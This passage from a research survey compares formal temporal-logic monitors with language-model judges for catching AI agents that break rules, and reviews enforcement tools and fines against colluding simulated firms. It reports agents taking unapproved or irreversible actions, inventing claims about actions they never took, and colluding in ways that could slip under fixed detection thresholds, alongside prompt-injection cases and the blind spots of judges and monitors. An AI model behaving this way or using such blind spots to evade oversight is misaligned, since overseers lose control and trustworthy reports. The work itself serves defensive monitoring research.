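Kekatos and colleagues got better results with a rule that uses more of the record. They compare two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the second, it goes to an account that appears only in an email from the attacker. The final call looks equally innocent in both, so a monitor has to check where the payee came from:

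□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p)).

This rule lets the agent transfer money only to someone who already appears as a sender or recipient in the account data. A similar rule covers emails to unknown recipients. The next table compares each with the corresponding general rule. Each row covers one rule in one setting, so the percentages are not comparable with the totals above.

| Setting | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
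|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work | Any message sent without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In banking, the narrower payee rule nearly halves the false alarms but misses about one in nine of the attacks the general rule detects. This comparison uses only 25 harmless runs, but the pattern held for other models. Across 700 harmless banking runs from all the models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Because it raises an alarm only where the general rule also does, it can't add false alarms, so the main test is how many attacks it misses.

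The improvement is smaller when the other general rules remain in force, because a harmless run may still trigger one of them. With both narrower rules in place across all four AgentDojo settings, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection fell only slightly, from 69.9% to 69.4%.

The shop could use the same idea by requiring every refund to go to the card that paid for the order. A monitor can check this from the order record, without a record of approvals. It would catch a refund to a stranger, but not the unapproved $620 refund on day 4, which went to the right customer.

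### How many alarms would be right?

Most of AgentDojo's recorded runs contain an attack, but an ordinary company would expect attacks to be rare. Let p be the share of runs with a successful attack, d the share of those that the monitor flags, and f the share of other runs that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs contain a successful attack. At the AgentDojo rates for the five general rules, the monitor flags about 7 of those 10 runs (70.1%) and about 290 of the other 990 (29.3%). About one alarm in 42 is correct, and the monitor misses about three attacks. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm needs about 25 hours to find the seven attacks.

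| Runs with a successful attack, per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 293 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 290 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 70 | 264 | 21% |

The false-alarm rate comes from only 123 harmless runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%. In the 1% case, that range gives about 218 to 374 false alarms. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag only about 0.7% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for selecting cases for people to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

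### Where the approvals went

Recorded approvals should remove many of these false alarms, since the monitor could ignore risky actions that somebody had authorised. But the three collections contain almost no approvals. STAC has a few, and a search of tool names finds explicit approvals in 2 of 571 R-Judge records and none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs.

Better record-keeping wouldn't have helped in AgentDojo. The user sends one message at the start of each run, and the agent then works alone until it finishes, so nobody can approve anything along the way. STAC has several user messages per attack, but the attacks succeed when the agent takes the harmful step without checking with the user.

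For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Its policies require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, such as a booking. The user writes an average of about seven messages per run. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of the runs, compared with 0.6% of the STAC attacks. Agent records can therefore contain approvals if the agent has to ask for them and someone is there to answer.

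About 89% of the τ-bench runs include a change, so around four in ten of the runs with a change show no explicit permission beforehand. In those cases, either the agent broke its policy or the search missed the user's wording. τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many a monitor would catch. Its approvals also come from customers, whose consent wouldn't satisfy the refund shop's rule 1.

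The three attack collections record the order of events but not their times, so nobody could use them to test rule 2 or rule 3. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. One such rule lets an agent send data out only if somebody consented within the past 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. This shows that MonPoly applies the formula correctly, but not how often real agents break such rules.

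### A record with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in an agent's record should have twelve fields. The payment on day 4 might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the payment | What it helps a monitor to check |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Day 4, 14:00 | Whether the agent met a deadline |
| Actor | The refund agent | Who is responsible |
| Tool | The payment tool | How the action took place |
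| Action | Pay a refund | Which rules apply |
| Object | The refund on this order | Whether a promise or approval concerns this refund |
| Recipient | The customer's card | Whether the right person got the money |
| Source | The order record | Where the card details came from |
| Approval ID | Empty | Whether a supervisor approved the payment |
| Session ID | The number of this conversation | Whether the customer's details were on file before it began |
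| State before | The shop owes $620 | Whether a payment was due |
| State after | The shop owes nothing | Whether the payment settled the debt |
| Trust domain | The shop's own systems | Whether the entry is reliable |

The existing collections record the tool and the action, and in some runs the object and the recipient. Kekatos and colleagues argue that the rest would be easy to add, because the program that runs the agent has all this information when it calls a tool. The program does have the time and the tool, but it has no record of an approval that a supervisor gave by telephone. The approval field is useful only if the shop requires supervisors to approve refunds through a system that issues a number.

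Rule 1 depends on the amount, but the list has no field for it. The shop would have to add one or calculate the amount from the states before and after. It would also have to keep the text of the agent's messages, because the promise on day 1 was not made through a tool call. The record must also include events the agent had no part in, such as the parcel's arrival.

A monitor's history must come from authenticated sources, because people other than the shop may be able to write into it.

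### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

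The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

As of December 2026, this duty doesn't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set two starting dates:

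- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

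One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the parts of the Act they cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and describes the rest as under development.

An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop would have to decide for itself what to record. A bank whose agent assesses loan applications would have to keep logs, but Article 12 doesn't tell it to record approvals or the source of each piece of information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures in such work come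 from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real oversight. A log might show that the bank's agent rejected an application at 14:00, but not whether the employee who was supposed to review the decision did so.

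## Does a formal monitor detect violations better than a language model acting as judge?

Instead of writing formulas, a shop with a good record of its agent's actions could give a language model that record and the three refund rules in English, and ask which rules the agent broke. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Using a judge takes far less preparation than writing formulas and a labelling function, and a judge can also apply rules that no formula captures, such as "be courteous".

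*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of three language models as judges of event sequences. A program generated 80 stories about a family of four, each a list of 6 to 30 events such as "Emily moved the tomato to the white crate". For each story, the models decided whether anyone had violated each of ten household norms. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three human readers in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and the small Llama 2 7B in 58%.

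ChatGPT-4's accuracy ranged from 100% for a ban on entering an occupied bathroom to 62.5% for a rule that most fruit and vegetables belong in the refrigerator. The model was more accurate on prohibitions (90%) than on obligations (82.5%).

The 86% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because most of the cases were not violations. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that the readers found and wrongly reported a violation in 4% of the other cases. These rates are consistent with 86% accuracy only if about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 79%.

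Some of the norms also tested general knowledge. One banned fruit and vegetables containing citric acid, so a model had to know whether beetroot contains it. A formal monitor would have needed a list of such foods. He and colleagues left the comparison with logic-based methods to future work.

### The auditing experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared their formal monitor, TRAC, with language models acting as judges. They first had agents built on several language models carry out simulated tasks: delivering 20 packages by truck, cooking a meal and taking a measurement with a thermometer in a laboratory. The agents were given 27 rules for the trucks, four for the kitchen and five for the laboratory, but sometimes broke them. One kitchen rule allowed an agent to take the knife only if it cut something within the next four steps.

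Four methods then searched the finished logs for violations:

| Method | What the language model received | What applied the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The log and the rules in English | The language model |
| Judge with examples | The same, with one to three examples for each rule | The language model |
| Judge with examples and labels | The same, with the propositions that were true at each step | The language model |
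| Monitor | An action and a proposition to check | TRAC, from the model's labels |

Alamdari and colleagues measured each method by its F1 score over 40 runs in each environment. The monitor consistently scored highest. Even with a small model as its labelling function, the monitor matched or beat the largest models used as judges, which cost much more to run.

The monitor also outperformed the judge in the truck environment, even though more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. This may be because a wrong label matters only if it changes whether some formula becomes False. The experiment also used the version of TRAC that restarts a formula after each verdict, so one wrong label couldn't ruin the results for the rest of a log.

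Some judges were given correct labels and told to treat them as true, but this didn't reliably improve their scores. Their remaining mistakes must therefore have come largely from applying the rules. For example, if an agent takes the knife at step 12, a judge has to remember this, check the next four steps for any cutting, and report a violation at step 16 if there was none. In the truck environment, it has to do similar work for 27 rules at once. TRAC keeps a separate formula for each rule and updates it at every step. The labels also made the judges' prompts longer, which may have cancelled some of their benefit.

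### What makes a rule hard to judge

Alamdari and colleagues then studied this weakness in isolation. They generated traces of random events, such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked models whether each trace satisfied a rule. Such events are trivial to label, and because they were random, a model couldn't rely on expectations about the world, such as that a payment usually follows an invoice. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

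The simple rule was

◇(A ∧ ○◇B),

which means that A happens at some point and B happens at some later step. The complex rule was a tree of such sequences. A toucan must appear, then later a crane or a pelican, then one of two further events depending on which bird it was, and so on until a deer completes the sequence. The tree has 16 acceptable paths.

The experimenters varied three things:

| What they varied | Range | Simple rule | Complex rule |
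|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events | 1 to 1,000 | Small models got worse from a gap of about 10 and fell almost to guessing; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too; small models fell to guessing |
| Rules to check at once | 1 to 20 | Small models got notably worse | Frontier models got worse too |
| Facts described at each step | One object to many | Small models got worse; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too |

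Progression, the rewriting method that TRAC uses, is unaffected by the distance between events. Once A has happened, the simple rule reduces to ◇B ("eventually B"), and the monitor keeps that formula until B happens. A language model acting as judge has to find both events in the full text and confirm their order.

Alamdari and colleagues wrote seven kinds of rule in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added. None of the three versions reliably improved accuracy across models and rules.

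These results don't mean a judge would fail on the refund trace, which has only four entries. Failure is more likely in a month's log, where hundreds of other customers' messages may separate an approval from its payment. The shop could reduce the distance by sorting the log by order number and giving the judge one refund at a time. The controlled tests don't cover this preparation. It would probably help with rules about a single refund, but it wouldn't help with a rule about all refunds together, such as a daily limit on the total.

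### How far the result reaches

Several features of the auditing experiment favour the monitor. Alamdari and colleagues determined the correct answers by running the same monitor with perfect labels. This is reasonable for exact rules, since nobody could dispute whether one package arrived before another, but it also makes the monitor's interpretation of every rule correct by definition.

One laboratory rule, for example, forbids an agent to look around twice in a row. Suppose that the formula is

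□(look → ○¬look)

and the agent looks around three times in a row. A person would probably count two violations, at the second and third looks. The monitor reports the second look and restarts the formula, which erases the fact that the agent has just looked around, so the third look counts as a first one. A judge that reported both would lose marks for a false alarm. Such cases may be rare, but they can only count against the judges.

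The rules also suited temporal logic. All of them had exact conditions, and none depended on whether a message was polite or an explanation misleading. The judges worked from rules in English, while the monitor was given ready-made formulas, so the experiment excluded any errors from translating the rules into logic.

The judges in the controlled tests had no external tools either. Current agents can write and run programs, and a few lines of code would solve any of those tests. Alamdari and colleagues suggest, as future work, having language models write code-based monitors. A judge that did this would no longer be an alternative to formal monitoring, because the program it wrote would apply the rule. An auditor could read, test and rerun that program.

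The strongest models in the experiment are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they can probably handle longer traces and more rules before their accuracy falls, but the experiment can't show how much longer or how many more.

### A newer judge with the rules in front of it

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a collection of 300 tasks for agents, provides evidence on a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Of these tasks, 86 specify forbidden actions, such as emailing an unauthorised recipient or deleting a calendar event that the request doesn't cover. A program checks the agent's tool calls and the servers' logs for these actions. It found 27 violations in more than 2,000 runs by five agents.

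The language-model judge received the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the source code of the checking program, but it still missed 12 of the 27 violations. When the experimenters added the complete server logs, the judge missed the same 12 and also wrongly flagged 2 of 50 clean runs as violations. On transcripts from all 14 agents in the study, it missed 37 of 96 violations.

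Human reviewers who didn't know which method had flagged a case agreed with the program on all 12 disputed violations. In some, the agent took an irreversible action before the user confirmed it, which resembles a breach of the refund agent's rule 1. The designers report that the judge couldn't reliably apply the rule from text alone and sometimes rationalised what the agent did.

This comparison counts only violations that the program found, so it can't show what the program missed. A judge that noticed a harmful action outside the declared list would have received no credit. The designers also tested one inexpensive model as the judge, and a stronger one might miss fewer violations. But the judge had both the rule and the evidence, so its failures support Alamdari and colleagues' finding that better information doesn't guarantee a model will apply a rule correctly.

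### A comparison that favours the judge

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, reached a different result in a setting much like the refund shop. A simulated support desk requires an agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, and then pay a refund or pass the case on. Mohammadi took correct runs and inserted a single fault into each, which produced 300 faulty runs to set beside 100 clean ones. A program with eight rules and a judge built on Qwen 2.5 14B, a fairly small model, then examined all 400:

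| Fault (50 runs each) | Found by the program | Found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0 | 50 |
| Requesting the policy for an invented product | 50 | 50 |
| Refunding without checking eligibility | 50 | 50 |
| Refunding an unauthorised amount | 50 | 50 |
| Stopping before acting or replying | 50 | 48 |
| Adding an invented promise or claim to the reply | 0 | 9 |
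| All faults | 200 of 300 | 257 of 300 |

Neither method flagged a clean run. The judge found more faults because the program had no rule about reading the policy and didn't check the wording of replies. The program caught every fault of the four types its rules covered. The runs were also short, since the correct procedure has six steps, so the judge never had to connect events that were far apart. This result is therefore compatible with the controlled tests.

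The judge's success depended on which model Mohammadi used, what it was given and what it was told to judge. When the same model was given only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 61% of the faulty runs but also 33% of the clean ones. Four of the six faults leave the reply unchanged, so it could not distinguish those runs from clean ones. When it was given every step but told to judge only the reply, it caught all the refunds made without an eligibility check but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent skipped the policy. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including 99% of the faulty ones and all of the clean ones, so its verdicts were useless.

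Even the better judge missed most of the invented claims. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run. It caught one invented sentence, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 runs where it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the same model tripled the number of judge calls without a measurable gain, because the verdicts mostly shared the same errors. On 32 of the 42 invented claims that the majority missed, none of the three verdicts had flagged the run.

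Inserted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi had a language model run the support desk 60 times. The program and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all of which stopped too early, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6. In the other 7, the agent should have passed the case on, but it only looked up the order and wrote a reply that sounded like a solution. Judges seem to overlook omissions when the surrounding text reads well. A monitor that tracks open duties would still list the duty to pass the case on, because it doesn't read the reply.

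### Dividing the work

Alamdari and colleagues recommend using a language model to label the events and formal logic to check their order. Some rules don't need the model. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write temporal rules directly over tool calls, including their arguments and results. For example, □(search → ◇cite) requires the agent to follow every search with a citation at some point. Checking a trace against these rules always gives the same score. Elkoussy and Perez also tested seven models as agents, and each did worst at making its tool calls in the required overall order. Rules about order may therefore be easy for an agent to break and hard for a judge to check, which would make them the best place for a team to start with formal monitoring.

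Judges are better suited to questions that have no exact rule. In *Claw-Eval*, they gave exactly the same score as human reviewers on 95% of 300 sampled items that called for judgement, such as the quality of a text. The shop could divide its own rules like this:

| Rule | What decides | What a language model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above $500 before approval | The monitor | Labels for written approvals, if the shop has no approval form |
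| A promised refund within five days of the return | The monitor, with a clock | Labels for promises |
| A report to finance within 24 hours of an unapproved payment | The monitor, with a clock | Nothing |
| No claims about actions that never happened | The monitor | A list of the actions that each reply claims |
| Courteous messages | A judge | The verdict |
| Sensible handling of cases that no rule covers | A judge, then a person | A list of suspicious steps |

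The fourth rule would target the invented subscription. A model would extract the claim "cancelled a subscription", and a program would look for a matching tool call. Mohammadi didn't evaluate a separate check of the reply, so this remains a proposal. Elkoussy and Perez use a simpler check, which requires every identifier, file path and number in the agent's answer to appear in some tool's output. It would catch an invented order number but not the sentence about the subscription, which contains no identifier, file path or number.

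Dividing the work this way doesn't make up for an incomplete log. The monitor that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged so many harmless runs because nobody had logged any approvals. A judge might have done better on some of these runs by treating the user's request to pay a bill as permission to pay it. A labelling function could make the same inference and pass it to the monitor, if the shop accepts a request as an approval.

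A language model can also help find missing rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, an AI-based tool that extracts checkable rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then evaluates traces against them. AgentPex found violations that checking only the outcome would miss, such as an agent bypassing a calculator that its instructions required.

Each new rule should be tested on ordinary runs before anyone relies on it. After the main comparison, Mohammadi wrote a rule requiring that the support desk's tools be called in the correct order. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had skipped the policy and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 language-model agent runs that the original eight rules had passed. Someone would have to read those 27 to find out whether the agent had been careless or the rule was too strict.

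## Should the monitor report, block or punish?

If the monitor only reports violations, a rule that is too strict wastes some of the shop's reading time, but if the monitor blocks the agent's actions, the same rule keeps customers from getting their money. The shop therefore has to choose a response as well as a rule. When the refund agent tries to pay the $620 at 14:00 on day 4, the monitor could allow the payment and notify finance, block it until a supervisor approves, or allow it and then fine or suspend the agent.

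| Response | What it needs | Effect on the unapproved payment | Effect on the missing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Someone who reads the alarm and can act on it | The money has gone, but a supervisor can review the case | Finance learns of the payment from the monitor, although the agent is still in breach |
| Block | A verdict before the act, and control of every route to the bank | The payment waits for approval | None, because there is no call to refuse |
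| Fine or suspend | An agent that responds to cost, or access that the shop can take away | The money has gone, but the agent may ask first next time | The agent may report next time |

### Blocking with a graph of events

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they take effect. Its policies are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that researchers developed for querying databases. One example is:

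```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The part before ":-" holds if everything after it holds. FORGE therefore denies action a if the action calls a protected service and has no approval. In the shop, the protected call would be a refund above $500.

To find out whether an approval exists, FORGE keeps a graph of events. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point, with an arrow to any later event it may have influenced. When the agent tries to pay, FORGE holds the call until the graph includes everything that led up to it. It then adds facts about the call's arguments and the user's identity, and works out every conclusion that follows from the rules. A denial overrides a permission, and the agent receives the reason for the denial. If the rules neither permit nor deny the call, a default applies.

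Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so they can follow a chain of influence of any length. For example, an event is "tainted" if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. FORGE can then block an email to an outsider if its history contains both untrusted text and a secret file, and allow it otherwise. An ordinary log might show that a supervisor approved something before 14:00 on day 4, but with the graph, the shop can require the approval to be among the events that led to this payment.

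FORGE guarantees that a denied call never runs if it intercepts every relevant action and its facts are correct. Agent code could bypass it by opening its own connection to the bank, and a misread approval would make its facts wrong.

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE in several settings:

| Test | Agent's model | Violations, without → with FORGE | Tasks completed | Mean time per run |
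|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a document that contains a planted request for secret data | GPT-4.1-mini | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 leaks | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 → 7.6 to 11.1 seconds |
| Reading drug labels, which requires a supervisor's approval | GPT-4.1 | 40 → 0 unauthorised queries | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 → 67.3 seconds |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% of attacks succeed | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.93 → 7.70 seconds |

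The drug-label test is closest to rule 1. FORGE blocked 40 queries, and the agents then asked for approval and tried again, which accounts for the extra time. The drawback was much larger in AgentDojo, where the agent completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks even in runs without an attack. With a simpler defence, in which a language model chooses which tools the agent may use for each request, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of tasks. Whether FORGE's stricter protection justifies the lower task completion depends on how much damage one successful attack can do.

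Blocking can also help an agent finish its task. On τ²-Bench, a later version of τ-bench, FORGE enforced the written policies of an airline and a shop on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Nearly all of the average airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call. A forbidden change to a booking usually makes the task fail, so blocking the change and telling the agent why lets it try again. The median run time rose by at most 7%, and the average cost by at most 4%.

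### Checking the order and arguments of tool calls

An agent can send an approved refund to the wrong account. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test customer who paid by credit card and insists on a refund to PayPal. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its prompt but still tried to refund the money to PayPal.

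Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. A developer states rules such as "before looking up an order, the agent must have identified its owner", with conditions on the arguments and results of both calls. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace so far into logic and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. It rejects the proposed call if no continuation of the trace could then satisfy the rules. It can have an open-weight model rewrite only the offending part of the call, such as the account number, but it has to request a whole new call from a closed model. If the trace doesn't show a fact it needs, such as how the customer paid, Agent-C looks it up in the shop's records.

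On τ-bench, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The design should produce perfect compliance if the rules are right, so the task completion results are more informative. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, that share rose from 26% to 53% on the shop tasks.

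A monitor that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, found that agents under other safeguards often kept repeating a blocked call. MENTOR also suggests what to do next. A language model first translates a company's manual into LTL formulas for the order of calls and separate conditions for their arguments. MENTOR then treats the formulas as a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and its environment, which chooses the results. At each position, it marks calls as unsafe if they break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable. It also marks which calls bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty.

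In the MENTOR example, an agent must check the distance of a trip before booking it, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seats are left. If the agent tries to book first, MENTOR returns the rule and a suggestion to check the distance. If the agent then requests business class without a reason, the calls are in the right order but the argument is wrong, and an SMT solver finds a permitted value, economy. A second language model labels the task description and any free-text results.

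Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent got it right in all five of five attempts. On MANTRA, a benchmark from the same group, the scores were:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, alone → with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, alone → with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Shop | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

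The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so Haiku's gain on the shop tasks could be due to chance. The added delay was negligible, and labelling cost at most 1.2 US cents per task. But even the best of these agents failed at least one attempt in nearly a quarter of the tasks. MENTOR also acts only on tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it isn't suitable for work that requires conversation with people. The refund agent could therefore use MENTOR for payments, but not for promises it makes in conversation.

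### A cheaper supervisor

Strict enforcement doesn't always cause the large loss of completed tasks seen in AgentDojo. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) reports almost no such loss on SOPBench, where agents must follow exact procedures in settings such as a bank and a library. Its supervisor, ContrAgent, checks contracts that pair an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee the agent must keep if that assumption holds. A refund contract might assume that the policy service supplies a valid limit, and require the agent to stay within it. If the service fails, that doesn't count as a violation by the agent.

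The agent's model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each of seven settings:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks refused | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| The procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| A second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

On SOPBench, written rules and the judging model interfered with permitted tasks more than the formal monitor, ContrAgent, because both caused too many refusals. When a procedure had ten or more conditions, an agent with the rules only in its prompt completed 18% of permitted tasks. ContrAgent still reduced success from 90% to 83% in one setting, because the agent didn't try again after receiving the explanation for a block. The benchmark also suits ContrAgent, since each task's procedure is already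 written as a graph of conditions and thresholds.

ContrAgent also did well on AgentDojo, where it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1% and lowered the task completion rate by less than one percentage point. This comparison is less useful to a company because Xiao and colleagues replayed old runs, so no agent had to recover from a block, and because ContrAgent took its list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions.

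### When the agent does nothing

Blocking cannot produce the missing report to finance, but it can leave the agent with little else to do. Xiao and colleagues allow contracts of the form

□(trigger → ○response),

which require the response to be the agent's next action. For rule 3, the trigger would be an unapproved payment and the response a report. ContrAgent would ask for the report and reject every other call until the agent made it. The agent could still stop, and the contract would then count as violated at the end of the session.

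MENTOR refuses an agent's call to declare its task done while a duty is open, up to a preset number of calls. This would suit rule 3, since the agent can write to finance straight after paying, but not rule 2, because the conversation on day 1 has to end while the parcel is still in the post. An agent that had to stay in the conversation until the refund was paid would have nothing to do for two days. For such a duty, the shop needs a program that wakes the agent before the deadline. Xiao and colleagues point out that FORGE's rules can require that something has already happened, but not that a follow-up action be taken.

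### Acting on a forecast

A monitor can also step in before the agent proposes a forbidden call. Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC to forecast violations within the next three steps. At each step, the monitor has the model write several possible continuations and checks each against the rules. The estimated risk is the share that contain a violation. Suppose that the refund agent has just read that the parcel is back, and 6 of 10 continuations include an unapproved payment. The risk is 60%, and if this is above a threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

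- Resampling: the model writes five possible outputs, and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Reminder: the monitor adds the rule at risk to the prompt, in the form that progression has left it, and asks the model to check that it complies.
- Substitution: the next output comes from a copy of the model with instructions only to respect the rules, and none to complete the task.

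Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each of their three simulated environments. The agents' prompts already included the rules at every step. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, but the most effective one varied. The agents' task scores didn't fall significantly.

These forecasts take a lot of compute, since ten continuations of three steps mean 30 extra outputs for each real one. They also leave out anything the agent might be sent in the meantime. In the shop, approvals come from a supervisor, so the forecast can't include the reply that would make the refund legitimate. Reminding the agent that it doesn't have approval yet would do little harm, but substituting another action might stop a refund that was about to become permissible.

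*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sampling with statistics from past runs. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts was followed by another. In the paper's example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that a run in its current state will stay safe, and it intervenes if that chance is too low.

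In tests with simulated household agents, giving the agent a new prompt at that point reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lost more tasks. The check took less than 50 milliseconds. In driving simulations, ProbGuard gave up to 16 seconds' warning at a threshold that raised no false alarms. The refund shop could compute similar odds only after recording many cases, and would probably have to start again whenever it changed the agent's model.

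### Fines for simulated firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model told to maximise profit, sold the same two products. They couldn't exchange messages but saw each other's past output. Such firms can collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to the rival.

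The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, a fixed text in their prompts forbade it. In the third, a program without a language model watched the market for signs of collusion and enforced a governance graph. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm could produce nothing for several rounds. Firms could also earn back good standing.

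| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prohibition made no reliable difference, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. It did so through frequent enforcement, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The average run had almost five fines, so fines did not deter these firms completely.

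The level of collusion is based on how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each market is, the same two quantities the enforcing program monitors. A firm could therefore learn to stay below the thresholds and still hold back output. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this.

### Is a penalty in a prompt a sanction?

In the older theory, a sanction uses up resources that the agent needs for its own goals. The simulated fines do this within the game, because the experimenters deducted them from the firm's profit and had told the model to maximise profit. But the model itself owns nothing and keeps nothing after the run. The fine is text in its prompt, and it counts as a loss only because another part of the prompt makes profit the goal.

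The wording of the notices may explain much of the difference between the governance graph and the prohibition. In every round, firms under the governance graph received a notice with their current status, the penalties and advice on how to recover, while those under the prohibition saw the same general text each time. The main comparison can't separate the effect of losing money from that of timely, specific feedback. A fourth group with the same notices but no deductions would help separate the two.

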